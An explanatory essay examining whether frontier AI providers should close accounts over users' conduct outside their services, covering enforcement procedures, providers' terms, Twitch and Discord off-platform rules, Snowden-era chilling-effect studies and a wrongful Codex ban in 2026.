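# Should frontier AI providers cut off access based on conduct outside their services?

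## How AI providers cut off users, and what counts as outside conduct

Frontier AI providers offer access to the most capable AI models, through an app or through a programming interface (an API) that other firms use to build their own products. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI) and SpaceXSI (Grok), formerly xAI. Most people reach these models through an account, which the provider can close.

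AI providers mostly cut off users for on-service conduct, which means what a person does with the provider's own products, including the prompts they type, the files they upload and the activity on their account. Off-service conduct is anything they do elsewhere, whether offline or on other companies' services. Suppose a man convicted of a bomb attack subscribes to an AI service and uses it to draft job applications. People disagree about whether the provider should act on his past when his prompts give it no reason to. The disagreement is about account-level enforcement, which means warning, limiting, suspending or banning the customer rather than only blocking a single request.

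### From a flag to a ban

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's April 28 post about violence, describes the company's whole procedure, from the first automated alert to contacting the police.

OpenAI first screens for misuse with software. It uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. These tools detect signals, which are pieces of information that make misuse of an account seem more or less likely. A message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several, so OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT itself to recognize warning signs that build slowly.

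When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained employee or contractor reads the exchange, the conversation around it, and the account's history. OpenAI says it includes this step because automated systems can catch a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A novelist's murder scene, for example, can use most of the same words as a real plan to kill someone. The reviewer may find a violation or a sign that the user could turn violent, escalate the case for closer review, or drop it as low risk.

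If the reviewer finds an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once. It may then ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones, because the user could otherwise sign up again with a second email address. The ban is therefore meant to apply to the person rather than a single account. To enforce it, OpenAI has to work out which accounts belong to whom, and it would need much the same ability to match a customer to a court record or a news report.

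The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision. How often such appeals succeed is a matter for the later section on wrongful bans.

In the small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. It deliberately keeps the criteria flexible because a user who is planning an attack may never state the target, the means and the date.

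OpenAI describes the reviewer as working from the account throughout this process. Outside information could enter through the company's blocklists, whose contents it does not explain, or through the user reports and outside notices that *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says it responds to. Those reports concern content on OpenAI's services, though. Neither document describes anyone looking into what a customer has done elsewhere.

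A ban is also the far end of a range. OpenAI's milder measures include:

- warnings about a possible violation and its consequences;
- limits on access to its products;
- blocks on sharing a particular piece of content;
- blocks on certain search results;
- restrictions on custom versions of ChatGPT that users have built and published;
- removal of posts from its forums, or restrictions on access to them.

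When deciding how to respond to a violation, OpenAI considers the law, the violation's severity, and whether the user has committed earlier ones. On a help page, OpenAI says it gives warnings for certain violations and may deactivate the account of a user who doesn't address them in time. The page also lists lockouts that are not penalties. OpenAI may suspend an account that seems to have been hijacked, and may deactivate one whose owner does not complete an identity or age check.

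Other companies have similar graduated penalties. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow down, limit, suspend or terminate their account, if it merely suspects a violation. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, the warning was added in the version that took effect on November 12, 2026. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users when it confirms a violation, and may restrict their use of the AI features or their entire Google account after repeated violations.

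Business customers tend to get more warning than consumers before they lose access. The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) gives customers at least two business days to fix most problems before the company suspends them for misuse, with exceptions for illegal activity, repeated material violations and urgent security risks. A consumer who uses Grok can lose access without notice.

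### Refusing, banning and reporting

In public debates about AI and crime, people often treat three separate decisions as one: whether to answer a request, whether to keep serving the customer, and whether to tell the police.

In a refusal, the model declines to answer a request or a filter blocks the output, so an innocent user loses one reply. Many innocent users get refusals, which is presumably why Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A refusal usually depends on what the user asked, not on who the user is. The main exception is verification programmes, which loosen some safeguards for users the provider has vetted.

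When a provider bans someone, it is judging how that person would use its service in the future. A ban blocks harmless uses as well as harmful ones, so a mistaken ban does far more harm than mistakenly refusing a single request.

When a provider reports a user to the police, it makes a judgement about real-world danger and gives private conversations to the state. The report does not determine whether the user keeps access. OpenAI notes that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user. It had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the 2026 shooting without telling the police. Companies also keep wide discretion over what they report. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) reserves the company's right to pass information about users to law enforcement at its "sole discretion". Child sexual abuse material is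 a special case, which OpenAI and SpaceXSI report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

Outside conduct matters more to some of these decisions than to others. A ten-year-old fraud conviction has almost no bearing on whether a model can safely answer a chemistry question. The provider also has nothing to report, because the police already know about the conviction. Nearly all of the disagreement is about whether the provider should close the person's account.

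### What the written rules allow

Anthropic comes closest to stating a principle. Its usage policy "focuses on how our products and services are used", and the prohibitions that follow cover things a person might do with Claude. Anthropic adds that the policy does not exclude any industry or line of business as such, provided the use complies. A gun manufacturer may not use Claude to design a gun, but could presumably use it to run payroll.

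Anthropic's contract with consumers, in force since October 8, 2025, is looser. It forbids "any other conduct" that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes the company or anyone else to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". The clause appears in a list of ways in which people may not "access or use" the services, so the natural reading confines it to use, although on its own it could cover a customer who becomes notorious for something unrelated to Claude. A later clause requires no misconduct and lets Anthropic end a paid subscription "at any time for any other reason", with a refund for the unused portion if the customer bought it on the company's website.

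OpenAI's usage policies arguably let it cut off a user for outside conduct, though its terms of use are narrower. *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, lists three main grounds for closing an account: a breach of OpenAI's rules, a legal obligation, and use of the services that could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, reserves the right to withhold access where OpenAI reasonably believes this necessary to protect "our service or users or anyone else", without mentioning how the person used the services. If OpenAI learned from a newspaper that a customer was stalking a former partner, it could arguably invoke this sentence even if the customer's chat history showed no misuse. The wording permits this, although OpenAI may not have intended it, since the sentence comes in a paragraph about revising the rules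 as people find new uses for the tools.

Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective July 30, 2026 in the United States version, come closer still to a rule about outside conduct. They allow Google to suspend or delete an account if "your conduct causes harm or liability" to a user, Google or anyone else, with examples including phishing, hacking, spam and harassment. The clause is not limited to conduct on Google's services, but it does require that the conduct cause harm or liability, whereas OpenAI's clause allows the company to act on a danger before any harm occurs. Google also commits to giving advance notice, a reason and a chance to respond, when that is reasonably possible and would not cause harm or compromise an investigation. These terms apply to Google's services generally, including Search and Maps. Its separate *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated December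 17, 2024, restricts only "your interactions with generative AI".

SpaceXSI claims the most freedom to cut off users. Under the consumer version of its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27, 2026, it may withdraw access "for any reason", or for no reason where the law permits. When it terminates a business customer at its own discretion, it gives 30 days' notice and refunds what the customer has prepaid. The list of forbidden acts in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, 2026, concerns use of the service, as Anthropic's does. SpaceXSI can still ban someone from Grok for off-service conduct because its terms allow a ban on almost any ground.

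Meta's *Terms of Service* bar "a convicted sex offender" from using Facebook. The wording covers Facebook, and Meta's AI products have additional terms. ConductAtlas gives January 1, 2025 as the effective date, but its *AI Products Subject To Meta AI Terms* also records a change to the document in April 2026.

Microsoft's revised Services Agreement for its consumer products took effect on September 30, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *Code of Conduct and Account Suspension*, Microsoft can close the whole account of a user who breaks its code of conduct, and the user then loses Outlook, OneDrive and Xbox as well as Copilot.

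What counts as outside conduct depends on how many services a company runs. A phishing campaign run through Gmail is outside conduct for Anthropic, which can't see it, but Google can see it on its own service. Google, Meta and Microsoft could therefore learn a great deal about a person's life without looking beyond their own services.

Several of these companies' terms already allow them to close an account over outside conduct. Customers can learn very little from those terms about which outside acts would lead to a ban, how the company would find out about them, or what proof it would require. The only precise rule about a crime is Meta's rule on sex offenders, which Meta wrote for a social network.

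### Five kinds of outside fact

"Outside conduct" covers facts that differ considerably in how easily a provider can verify them and in how they relate to AI.

*Grave crimes* include murder, terrorism and the sexual abuse of children. Meta, for example, excludes convicted sex offenders. Because its rule requires a conviction, a court has already tested the evidence. A rule that also covered arrests or accusations in the press would lack that safeguard.

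*Attacks on computer systems.* Google's clause on hacking and phishing belongs here. Such attacks are usually crimes too, but they deserve separate treatment because the attacker has a more obvious way to misuse a model than someone who has committed an assault. A person who breaks into company networks with his own code can ask a model for better code.

*Speech and affiliation.* This covers what people post, which groups they join and whom they support. The terms described above do not list lawful opinions held elsewhere as a ground for a ban. A hypothetical example would be a provider closing an account because its owner praised an armed movement on social media. A provider may already have the data for such a decision. When someone signs in to Grok with an X account, SpaceXSI may import their X post history, including posts to and from protected accounts they can view. SpaceXSI does not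 say in its terms that it would judge anyone by those posts.

*Bans by other companies.* Suppose OpenAI bans a user for writing malware, and the user opens a Claude account the next morning. The written rules deal with a company's own bans. SpaceXSI excludes anyone it has previously removed, and Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new or borrowed account. Meta already shares data among its own companies when it detects misuse or harmful conduct by someone using one of its products. Sharing between competitors is difficult because the second company would learn of the ban but might receive none of the evidence behind it.

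*Status.* A customer's status includes nationality, place of residence, ownership and presence on a sanctions list. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude people and organisations that American trade law bars them from serving, and Anthropic names the lists, including the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals. Governments often put people on such lists because of something they did, but the provider only checks whether a customer is listed, without assessing the conduct itself.

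Anthropic's ownership rule is the most far-reaching restriction based on status. Anthropic has long offered Claude only in certain countries, which do not include China, but a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. Anthropic argued that a parent company in an unsupported region can face legal demands to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its subsidiary would find these demands hard to resist. The present usage policy forbids access that violates the Supported Regions Policy, and the consumer terms make compliance with that policy a condition of use.

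Anthropic's focus on how people use its products has at least one large exception, its ownership rule. The rule would exclude a Singapore firm that uses Claude to translate restaurant menus if a Chinese parent held 60 per cent of its shares. A clean record would not help the firm, because the exclusion does not depend on its conduct. It could regain access only by changing its owners or by showing that Anthropic had misread the share register. Ownership is therefore much simpler to judge than conduct, where the provider must decide what happened and how much it matters. But the rule is still based on a prediction of misuse from facts outside the account, which is exactly the kind of reasoning that critics of bans for outside conduct object to.

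### Four positions

One camp holds that a provider should judge customers only by what they do with its service and leave their other conduct to the courts. A second would exclude people only for a short list of grave acts, wherever those acts took place. A third would have providers check who their customers are and base their access on how far they can be trusted, with the most dangerous capabilities limited to people who have passed a check. A fourth treats access to frontier models as an essential service, like electricity or a bank account, which a company may withdraw only on narrow grounds and after a fair procedure.

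## The case for judging only use of the service, and the evidence on chilling effects

The use-only view is that a provider should judge customers only by how they use its models. People who hold it can believe that a murder matters far more than any breach of a usage policy and still think an AI company is the wrong body to judge it. Critics of social media companies developed much of this argument years ago, when some of those companies began to punish users for things they had done elsewhere.

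### What a provider can see and prove

If a customer asks Claude to write ransomware, Anthropic has the whole conversation and its own rule against ransomware, so it can show the customer why it closed the account. But if a stranger emailed Anthropic to say that the customer broke into a hospital's network last year, Anthropic's staff would have to find out whether the break-in happened, whether the person named in the email did it, whether the account belongs to that person, and whether the stranger has a grudge.

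The legal scholar Matthew Marinett (2021), in *The new frontier of platform policy*, examined this problem at Twitch, a streaming site that bans people for some serious acts committed elsewhere. He argues that a company has no special access to the facts about such acts, so it depends on evidence from third parties, which it has little expertise in obtaining, checking or weighing. Its investigations involve highly sensitive events, and when it bans someone after a public accusation, onlookers may take the ban as proof. Marinett wants much stronger procedures around these rules rather than an end to them. People who favor judging only use of the service doubt that companies will ever build such procedures, and would rather companies not judge outside conduct at all.

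The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposed Twitch's policy outright. It pointed out that platforms already struggle to judge behaviour on their own services, because even a complete record does not reliably reveal intent or context. Staff who misread a full conversation will presumably do worse with a screenshot from an angry former colleague. Cato also claimed that most bad behaviour elsewhere spills over onto the platform, where the ordinary rules cover it, and that the police should deal with real threats that don't spill over.

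Cato gave no figures for the spillover, but its claim is close to true by definition for the AI harms that most concern a provider. A model can only contribute to a crime if somebody uses it, and the use normally leaves a record. The record may look innocent, which is a real weakness of the position. Twitch also has a reason for outside rules that AI providers mostly lack. Its users meet one another, so a streamer who assaults fans at conventions could find his next victim through the site, whereas private conversations with ChatGPT don't put a violent user in contact with other people.

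### Privacy and neutrality

A provider that wanted to apply an outside-conduct rule evenly would have to check all its customers, linking accounts to names, and names to court records, news reports and social media posts. Anthropic forbids its customers to do much of this with Claude, including tracking people's online activities or associations without consent, and scoring individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent. These rules bind customers, not Anthropic, and they exempt analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection. A provider could therefore write a background check into its terms and treat everyone who clicked "accept" as having agreed. But if Anthropic thinks it wrong for a landlord to use Claude to rate tenants by their social behaviour without telling them, it would need a good reason to rate its own customers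 that way.

The provider could instead wait for news reports or complaints. This is less intrusive, but it makes access depend on whether a user is famous or has enemies. Two men might commit the same assault, and only the one whose victim wrote to OpenAI would lose his account.

Even a short list of forbidden acts that looks uncontroversial takes political judgement to apply. The Cato Institute asked whether lawful self-defence would count as deadly violence, and who decides which groups are hate groups. Its best example is a tweet from the American military that showed a B-2 bomber and joked that it would be the last thing young people saw if they tried to raid Area 51. Taken literally, this is a threat of mass violence. Nobody would ban the Pentagon for it, but a company with a rule against such threats has to explain why this joke is acceptable and a similar one from another country's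 air force, or from a militia, is not.

AI providers have customers on opposite sides of many wars and most elections. A provider that judges only use of its service can ignore their causes and check only whether a prompt seeks prohibited help, such as with a bomb. It still has to make some political judgements. Anthropic's usage rules forbid promoting "hateful behavior" and spreading "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a group, and people disagree about both. But Anthropic makes those judgements about text that someone asked Claude to produce, not about everything its customers say in public.

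Cato's last complaint was that such rules begin to work like law. Someone who knows that one site is strict can save wilder remarks for another. But if the strict site punishes what people say anywhere, they have to follow its rules everywhere or stop using it. Cato conceded that a terrorist would not care about losing a Twitch account, but thought the threat of a ban might dissuade someone from joining a hate group, or at least from announcing it. Many people would welcome that effect. The worry is that the same pressure would also deter lawful and useful speech, and there is some evidence about how easily this happens.

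### Searching and reading after Snowden

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or work for fear of a penalty. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not do. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of the internet the agency could monitor. The surveillance was already under way, so researchers had an unusual chance to measure the effect of learning about it, by comparing what people looked up before and after his disclosures.

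Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of search terms, to compare searches before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance revelations. They studied 282 terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each one was, including whether it might get the searcher into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. Many of the terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and about 50, according to Priceonomics, were relatively neutral. After the revelations, the search index for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Users in other countries also cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts", but Americans did not, so a general loss of interest in awkward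 topics is a less likely explanation for the American result.

The press exaggerated the paper's finding. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post about the paper on the statistics blog StatsChat, called one headline a wild exaggeration for claiming that Americans had stopped searching on forbidden words. The post described a small but definite change in the United States, while searching in general kept growing.

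Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) built on this design with better data. Penney took the Homeland Security keywords listed under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "nuclear enrichment", and found the 48 matching English Wikipedia articles. He added up their page views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. These were raw counts, unlike the Google index. He used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The first line shows whether traffic was already falling, so an existing decline isn't mistaken for an effect of the disclosures.

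The size of the drop depends on how it is measured. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports a simple comparison of averages, with 526,614 fewer views a month after June 2013, a fall of about 19.5 per cent, from roughly 2.7 million to 2.2 million. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, gives a drop of nearly 30 per cent, and a larger one for the topics that survey respondents had rated as especially private. The figure of nearly 30 per cent presumably comes from the fitted lines.

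Penney acknowledged that the difference in averages might partly reflect falling traffic to Wikipedia as a whole. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, may also have distorted the comparison by raising interest in terrorism just before the point where his two lines meet. But the pattern across topics is harder to dismiss, because a general decline in traffic would not obviously affect the most private subjects most.

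Penney himself describes a 2013 experiment in which Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people behave more conventionally. They thought privacy scholars had overstated the danger, but warned that their participants had chosen to take part in the exposure and may already have been more conformist than most people.

### From a government's surveillance to a company's ban

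These findings carry over to AI providers only in part, and they do not all favour the use-only position.

A government can impose harsher penalties than an AI provider. It can search a house, put someone on a watch list or prosecute. OpenAI can close an account, but the customer can open another with Google or download an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own computer without the developer's permission. A ban should therefore frighten people less, but it is also much more likely. Hardly anybody in 2013 suffered anything for reading an encyclopedia article about dirty bombs, whereas AI providers do close accounts over particular topics, and their customers read about it on Reddit. A programmer who relies on one AI tool throughout the working day may worry more about losing it than about an unlikely government investigation.

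In the Snowden studies, Marthews, Tucker and Penney all measured whether people avoided a topic on services that they thought someone was watching. The nearest equivalent is a ChatGPT user who avoids asking about explosives because OpenAI scans the conversation, which it would also do under a use-only policy. So the studies are, if anything, evidence that monitoring use has a chilling effect. They do not show that people would change what they post on X for fear of losing access to Claude, and the case for that effect rests on analogy.

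Penney's later work comes somewhat closer because it includes surveillance by companies. *Internet Surveillance, Regulation, and Chilling Effects Online* (Penney, 2017) compared how people expected to react to hypothetical scenarios involving a law against cyberbullying, surveillance by the government or by companies, and an online regulatory scheme. Citizen Lab's *Jon Penney on the Chilling Effects of Online Surveillance* (2017) puts the sample at over 1,200 internet users. Women and younger people were more likely to say they would hold back, and Penney found them less likely to take steps to defend themselves. What people expect to do in a survey is weaker evidence than what they looked up.

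In the survey, Penney found what he calls secondary chilling effects, in which people hold back because someone in their social network has received a legal notice. The mechanism would be similar for an email from OpenAI, though such an email is not a legal notice, so a single ban for outside conduct could affect many people who kept their accounts.

The other result complicates the case for judging only use of the service. Penney found that a law against cyberbullying might make women more willing to share things online. If that is right, a rule against harassment can protect some people's speech while restraining others'. A stalker who reads everything a woman posts is already chilling her speech. An AI provider can do less than a legislature to help her, but it is too simple to say that rules about outside conduct silence people.

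### The researcher and his television

An episode in October 2026 shows how a ban can deter people even when nobody outside the company knows what caused it.

That autumn many people were using AI coding agents to reverse engineer devices and programs, taking their code apart to work out how they function. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this easy enough for amateurs. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Jason Koebler (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that owners put new operating systems on their smart televisions and revived gadgets that the manufacturers had abandoned. One of them, a security researcher who posts on X as log4j, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex on Samsung televisions.

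The fullest chronology comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). According to this report, log4j published his work on a 2025 Samsung TV on October 21 and announced on October 23 that OpenAI had closed his account for "cyber abuse". He said he lost about $500 in credit. He also said he had only reverse engineered his own devices, locally, and had never used OpenAI's tools to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). According to the same report, OpenAI restored his access on November 3 and apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email did not mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong.

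The timing is the only evidence that OpenAI saw the publicity and punished him for it, and several things point the other way. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) collects other complaints. One user posted on October 12, well before the television became news, about losing a four-year-old account after trying the same tool with Codex. Another developer received a "Cyber Abuse" warning on November 2 after asking Codex for a security review of their own code. The common factor was how these people used Codex. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied to the complaints on October 26 that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering with Codex. A decision boundary is the line at which a classifier stops treating a request as harmless, so he was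 evidently describing a fault in the automated screening of use.

Koebler saw the restrictions as big AI companies protecting big hardware companies. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted by VPNLab, thought the labs were under pressure not to help criminal hackers and had set their filters too strictly. Gogineni's explanation fits Brown's reading better. But OpenAI has not published the cause of this ban, and the account could have triggered a filter for a reason nobody has mentioned.

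On October 24, another researcher with a television could see that log4j had used Codex, published his results, and then lost his account, but OpenAI had given her no way to tell which of these mattered. Suppose a ban would cost her $5,000 in lost work, and a blog post about her television is worth $200 to her. If she thinks publishing would raise her chance of a ban by more than four percentage points, she is better off keeping quiet. She would stay quiet even if her estimate were wrong and OpenAI didn't care what she wrote on her blog. One sentence from OpenAI saying that a filter had misread the Codex sessions would have removed her fear of publishing, though she might still have hesitated to use Codex on the television.

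Users who lose access without explanation guess at the reason. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) describes a wave of unexplained deactivations that began on November 7. One user suspected that the cause was logging in through servers in different countries, though the site noted that this was only a guess. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about bans in June 2026, a support representative confirmed that a known issue had deactivated some accounts whose owners had done nothing wrong.

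Some researchers have already changed how they work. According to VPNLab, Brown told 404 Media that he was getting his own machines to run models on because the large companies' policies could shift "without warning on the same model". He had used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. His research continued, but Koebler points out that the people most likely to stop are ordinary owners, who have neither the computer nor the skill to do the same. Not everyone who pulled back that autumn was responding to the AI companies. Koebler listed the closure of Decomp.wtf, a site that helped people take games apart, alongside the bans, but its author said he had closed it because other people in the field objected.

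The episode supports the use-only position only in part. If OpenAI can misjudge a man when it holds all his prompts, it will probably do worse with rumours about his life elsewhere. But the main argument for the position was that a provider can show the customer the evidence, and by log4j's account OpenAI showed him only a two-word category. A use-only rule prevents the fear of being judged on outside conduct only if customers can tell that the provider follows it, and for that they need reasons as well as a route of appeal.

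### When a provider learns of a threat

The main objection to the use-only position is that a provider sometimes learns of a danger without looking for it. If a provider receives a credible warning that a user intends to kill someone, it would be irresponsible to keep serving him as though nothing had happened.

A California court faced a similar case in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a woman sued OpenAI, saying she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend. A mental health facility had recently released him, and she expected him to use ChatGPT again to plan threats against her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing on May 6. The case was urgent because of his release, which happened outside the service. But the woman also alleged that he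 had already used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her, and that the chatbot had fed his delusions. If that is true, a provider that judges only use of its service would still have had grounds to ban him.

The harder case is one in which the user hasn't misused the service. Suppose a woman sends OpenAI a copy of a court order that forbids her former husband to contact her, and a message in which he threatens to find her new address. He has a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's systems have flagged nothing. A ban would take away his help with recipes and tax returns because of a danger that isn't evident from how he uses the service, but ignoring her letter seems worse.

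Defenders of the use-only position can reply that the letter justifies a closer look at the account. A reviewer would confirm that the account is his and read the recent conversations with the threat in mind. A request for ways to trace someone through her sister's photographs might pass an automated filter, but a reviewer who knows about the court order would see that it could be an attempt to find her. If the reviewer finds that he has been hunting for her, OpenAI bans him for that and can show him the messages. If the reviewer finds nothing, he keeps the account, and the extra scrutiny ends on a fixed date. In either case, OpenAI can refer the threat to the police, who can question him and check the facts.

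OpenAI already combines outside information with evidence of use when it investigates hackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that Russian-speaking criminals were using to try to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because it had seen them posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. In another case study from October 2025, also called *Cyber Operation*, OpenAI matched the activity of a cluster of Korean-language accounts with a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. The Telegram posts and the Trellix report helped investigators understand who was behind the accounts, but the malware work was enough for a ban by itself.

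A provider's usage logs can also correct a false impression created by public posts. OpenAI once investigated an account on X that seemed to be a Russian troll powered by its models. Its logs showed that the models had mostly received instructions to be argumentative, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat, and that they had not generated an insult that appeared in one of the posts. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably staged the affair to mislead people about how its models were being used.

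The privacy argument also applies to closer review, which lets a stranger read a person's private conversations because of something a third party said. An abusive man could report his former wife and have her conversations read. A provider would need to ask for firmer evidence than an accusation, such as a court order, a police report or the threatening message itself, and it should tell the accuser nothing about what it finds. Even so, an innocent person will sometimes lose some privacy, though this is a smaller loss than losing the account and easier to keep brief.

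Review also works badly when the misuse looks ordinary. The husband might ask only for bus times to the town where she now lives. With the most dangerous subjects, one good answer may do the harm before any reviewer sees it. The provider could tighten the filters on an account under review, so that the model refuses borderline requests it would grant to other customers. A strict defender of the use-only position cannot accept that without compromising, because it limits a customer for a reason other than his use of the service.

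## The case for excluding people for a short list of grave acts

A provider that takes the second position can close the account of someone whose chats are entirely innocent. For example, it could exclude a man who has tried to poison a reservoir before he asks about toxins. Supporters argue that a few outside acts are so serious, and so close to what a model could help with, that waiting for misuse means accepting the risk of another victim. They want a short list of such acts, published in advance, and good proof that the person committed one. The rule would then not affect most customers, and the provider would stay out of disputes over ordinary bad behaviour.

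Meta's ban on convicted sex offenders is a rule of this kind, but Twitch has a much fuller one.

### Twitch's list

Twitch's first rule on conduct outside its service, a single line from 2018, allowed it to act on hateful conduct or harassment if the target was a Twitch user. The rule was first seriously tested in the summer of 2020, when hundreds of people in the games industry described sexual harassment and assault. Marinett recounts that Twitch indefinitely suspended several well-known streamers without explaining what evidence it had used.

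The company replaced this loose rule in April 2021. Twitch's *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021) distinguishes harassment that spills over from Twitch from acts that happen entirely elsewhere. If a streamer abuses someone during a broadcast and carries on over Twitter, Twitch counts the tweets when it judges the broadcast. For acts with no link to anything on Twitch, it listed these examples:

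- deadly violence and violent extremism;
- terrorist activity or recruiting;
- explicit or credible threats of mass violence;
- leading or belonging to a known hate group;
- sexual assault, or being an accomplice to it;
- sexual exploitation of children;
- acts that directly endanger the Twitch community, such as threatening violence at a Twitch event;
- explicit or credible threats against Twitch or its staff.

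Anyone can report such an act to Twitch by email, and Twitch might also open a case itself after seeing a news story or police report, according to Fortune (2021). The evidence can include links, screenshots, video, interviews and police filings, but Twitch's own team or an outside law firm has to verify it. The firm, which Twitch has not named, specialises in workplace and campus investigations, including sexual assault cases. Twitch doesn't require a conviction. It acts on a "preponderance of evidence", meaning the accusation is more likely true than false. It takes no action against the accused person's account until the investigation ends. It also suspends people who submit many frivolous reports.

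Only a small group at Twitch and the law firm sees the reports. Twitch tells the people involved, but not the public, how a case ended. It warns some users that they are under investigation, but may withhold the warning to preserve evidence if the behaviour is illegal. Since nearly everything on the list is a crime, that exception could cover most cases.

Twitch said it could not investigate other kinds of outside conduct, because the work is slow and expensive and depends on evidence from the police and other services. Its *Community Guidelines* now add that the company does not monitor other websites for violations and will not act on outside content created before March 5, 2018.

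Twitch has since expanded the list. Tubefilter (2023) reported that in October 2023 Twitch added doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, with malicious intent) and swatting (sending armed police to someone's home with a false emergency call). The current list also includes sponsors of hate groups and persistent "misinformation superspreaders". In 2021 Twitch said it was prioritising offences that pose an immediate threat to physical safety. Swatting clearly poses such a threat, but spreading misinformation mostly doesn't, so a critic can fairly say that Twitch has already extended a list of grave acts to cover a kind of speech.

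Twitch now says explicitly that screenshots from people who were not directly involved, and who might have edited them, are generally not enough proof without other verifiable evidence.

Twitch has shown that a company can write such a rule and hire people to run it, but how well this works is hard to judge, and the error rate is unknown. Marinett found nothing about outside conduct in Twitch's transparency report for 2020, and press coverage is mostly about famous streamers.

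### Protecting the accuser and the accused

Marinett thinks a company that bans people for abuse elsewhere owes the accused a better hearing than it would give someone who broke a rule on its site. The company is less likely to get the facts right, and the usual penalty is an indefinite suspension, which can end a streamer's income. Twitch adopted the preponderance standard that courts use in civil cases, but did not show that it had the procedural safeguards and appeals that courts use with it. According to one reporter, Twitch said people under investigation would get a chance to respond, but Marinett could not find this in the policy.

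One of the 2020 suspensions shows what can go wrong. Twitch suspended a professional fighting-game player after he was accused of having a sexual relationship with a minor and apologised for it. Other accounts then cast doubt on the accusations. The player withdrew his apology and said he had been the victim of an assault, which he had understood only after therapy. He later said he had appealed. Marinett takes no view on who was telling the truth, but argues that even a confession may not settle the matter. He adds that nobody outside Twitch knew whether the suspension rested on the confession or what evidence would reverse it.

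But the person who reports an assault also needs more protection than someone who flags a rude comment. She may fear reprisals and want to stay anonymous, yet the accused can hardly answer an accusation without knowing what he allegedly did, when, and to whom. Even if Twitch says only that it banned a man for sexual assault, his friends may work out who reported him. If it gives no reasons, however, its decisions look arbitrary and future victims can't tell whether anyone takes reports seriously.

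Marinett does not claim to resolve this, but he argues that both sides would gain if Twitch explained its general procedure, including who decides, what evidence counts and when the accused can reply. Twitch could do so without identifying anybody. He also cites an argument, from research on campus sexual assault, that a thorough and fair process can help victims recover.

For an AI provider, the severity of the conflict depends on where the information comes from. The conflict barely arises with a public conviction for terrorism, because a court has already heard the defence and the provider can cite the judgment without exposing anyone. If the information is a private accusation of rape, the conflict is as severe as it was for Twitch. This is a good reason for an AI company's list to favour acts that a court has already judged.

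### Discord, Patreon and Meta

The chat service Discord was cautious at first. Its *Addressing Harmful off Platform Behavior* (2022) treated violence, threats and sexual abuse of children outside Discord as a reason to review an account and a factor in deciding whether the account had broken a specific Discord rule. A defender of the use-only view might accept extra scrutiny close to this. By March 2024, Discord's *Off-Platform Behaviors Policy Explainer* (2024) treated the outside behaviour itself as a violation. The explainer's current version covers activity that physically harms others or risks doing so. Discord must have "high confidence" both that the act happened and that it is linked to the account, which sounds stricter than Twitch's test.

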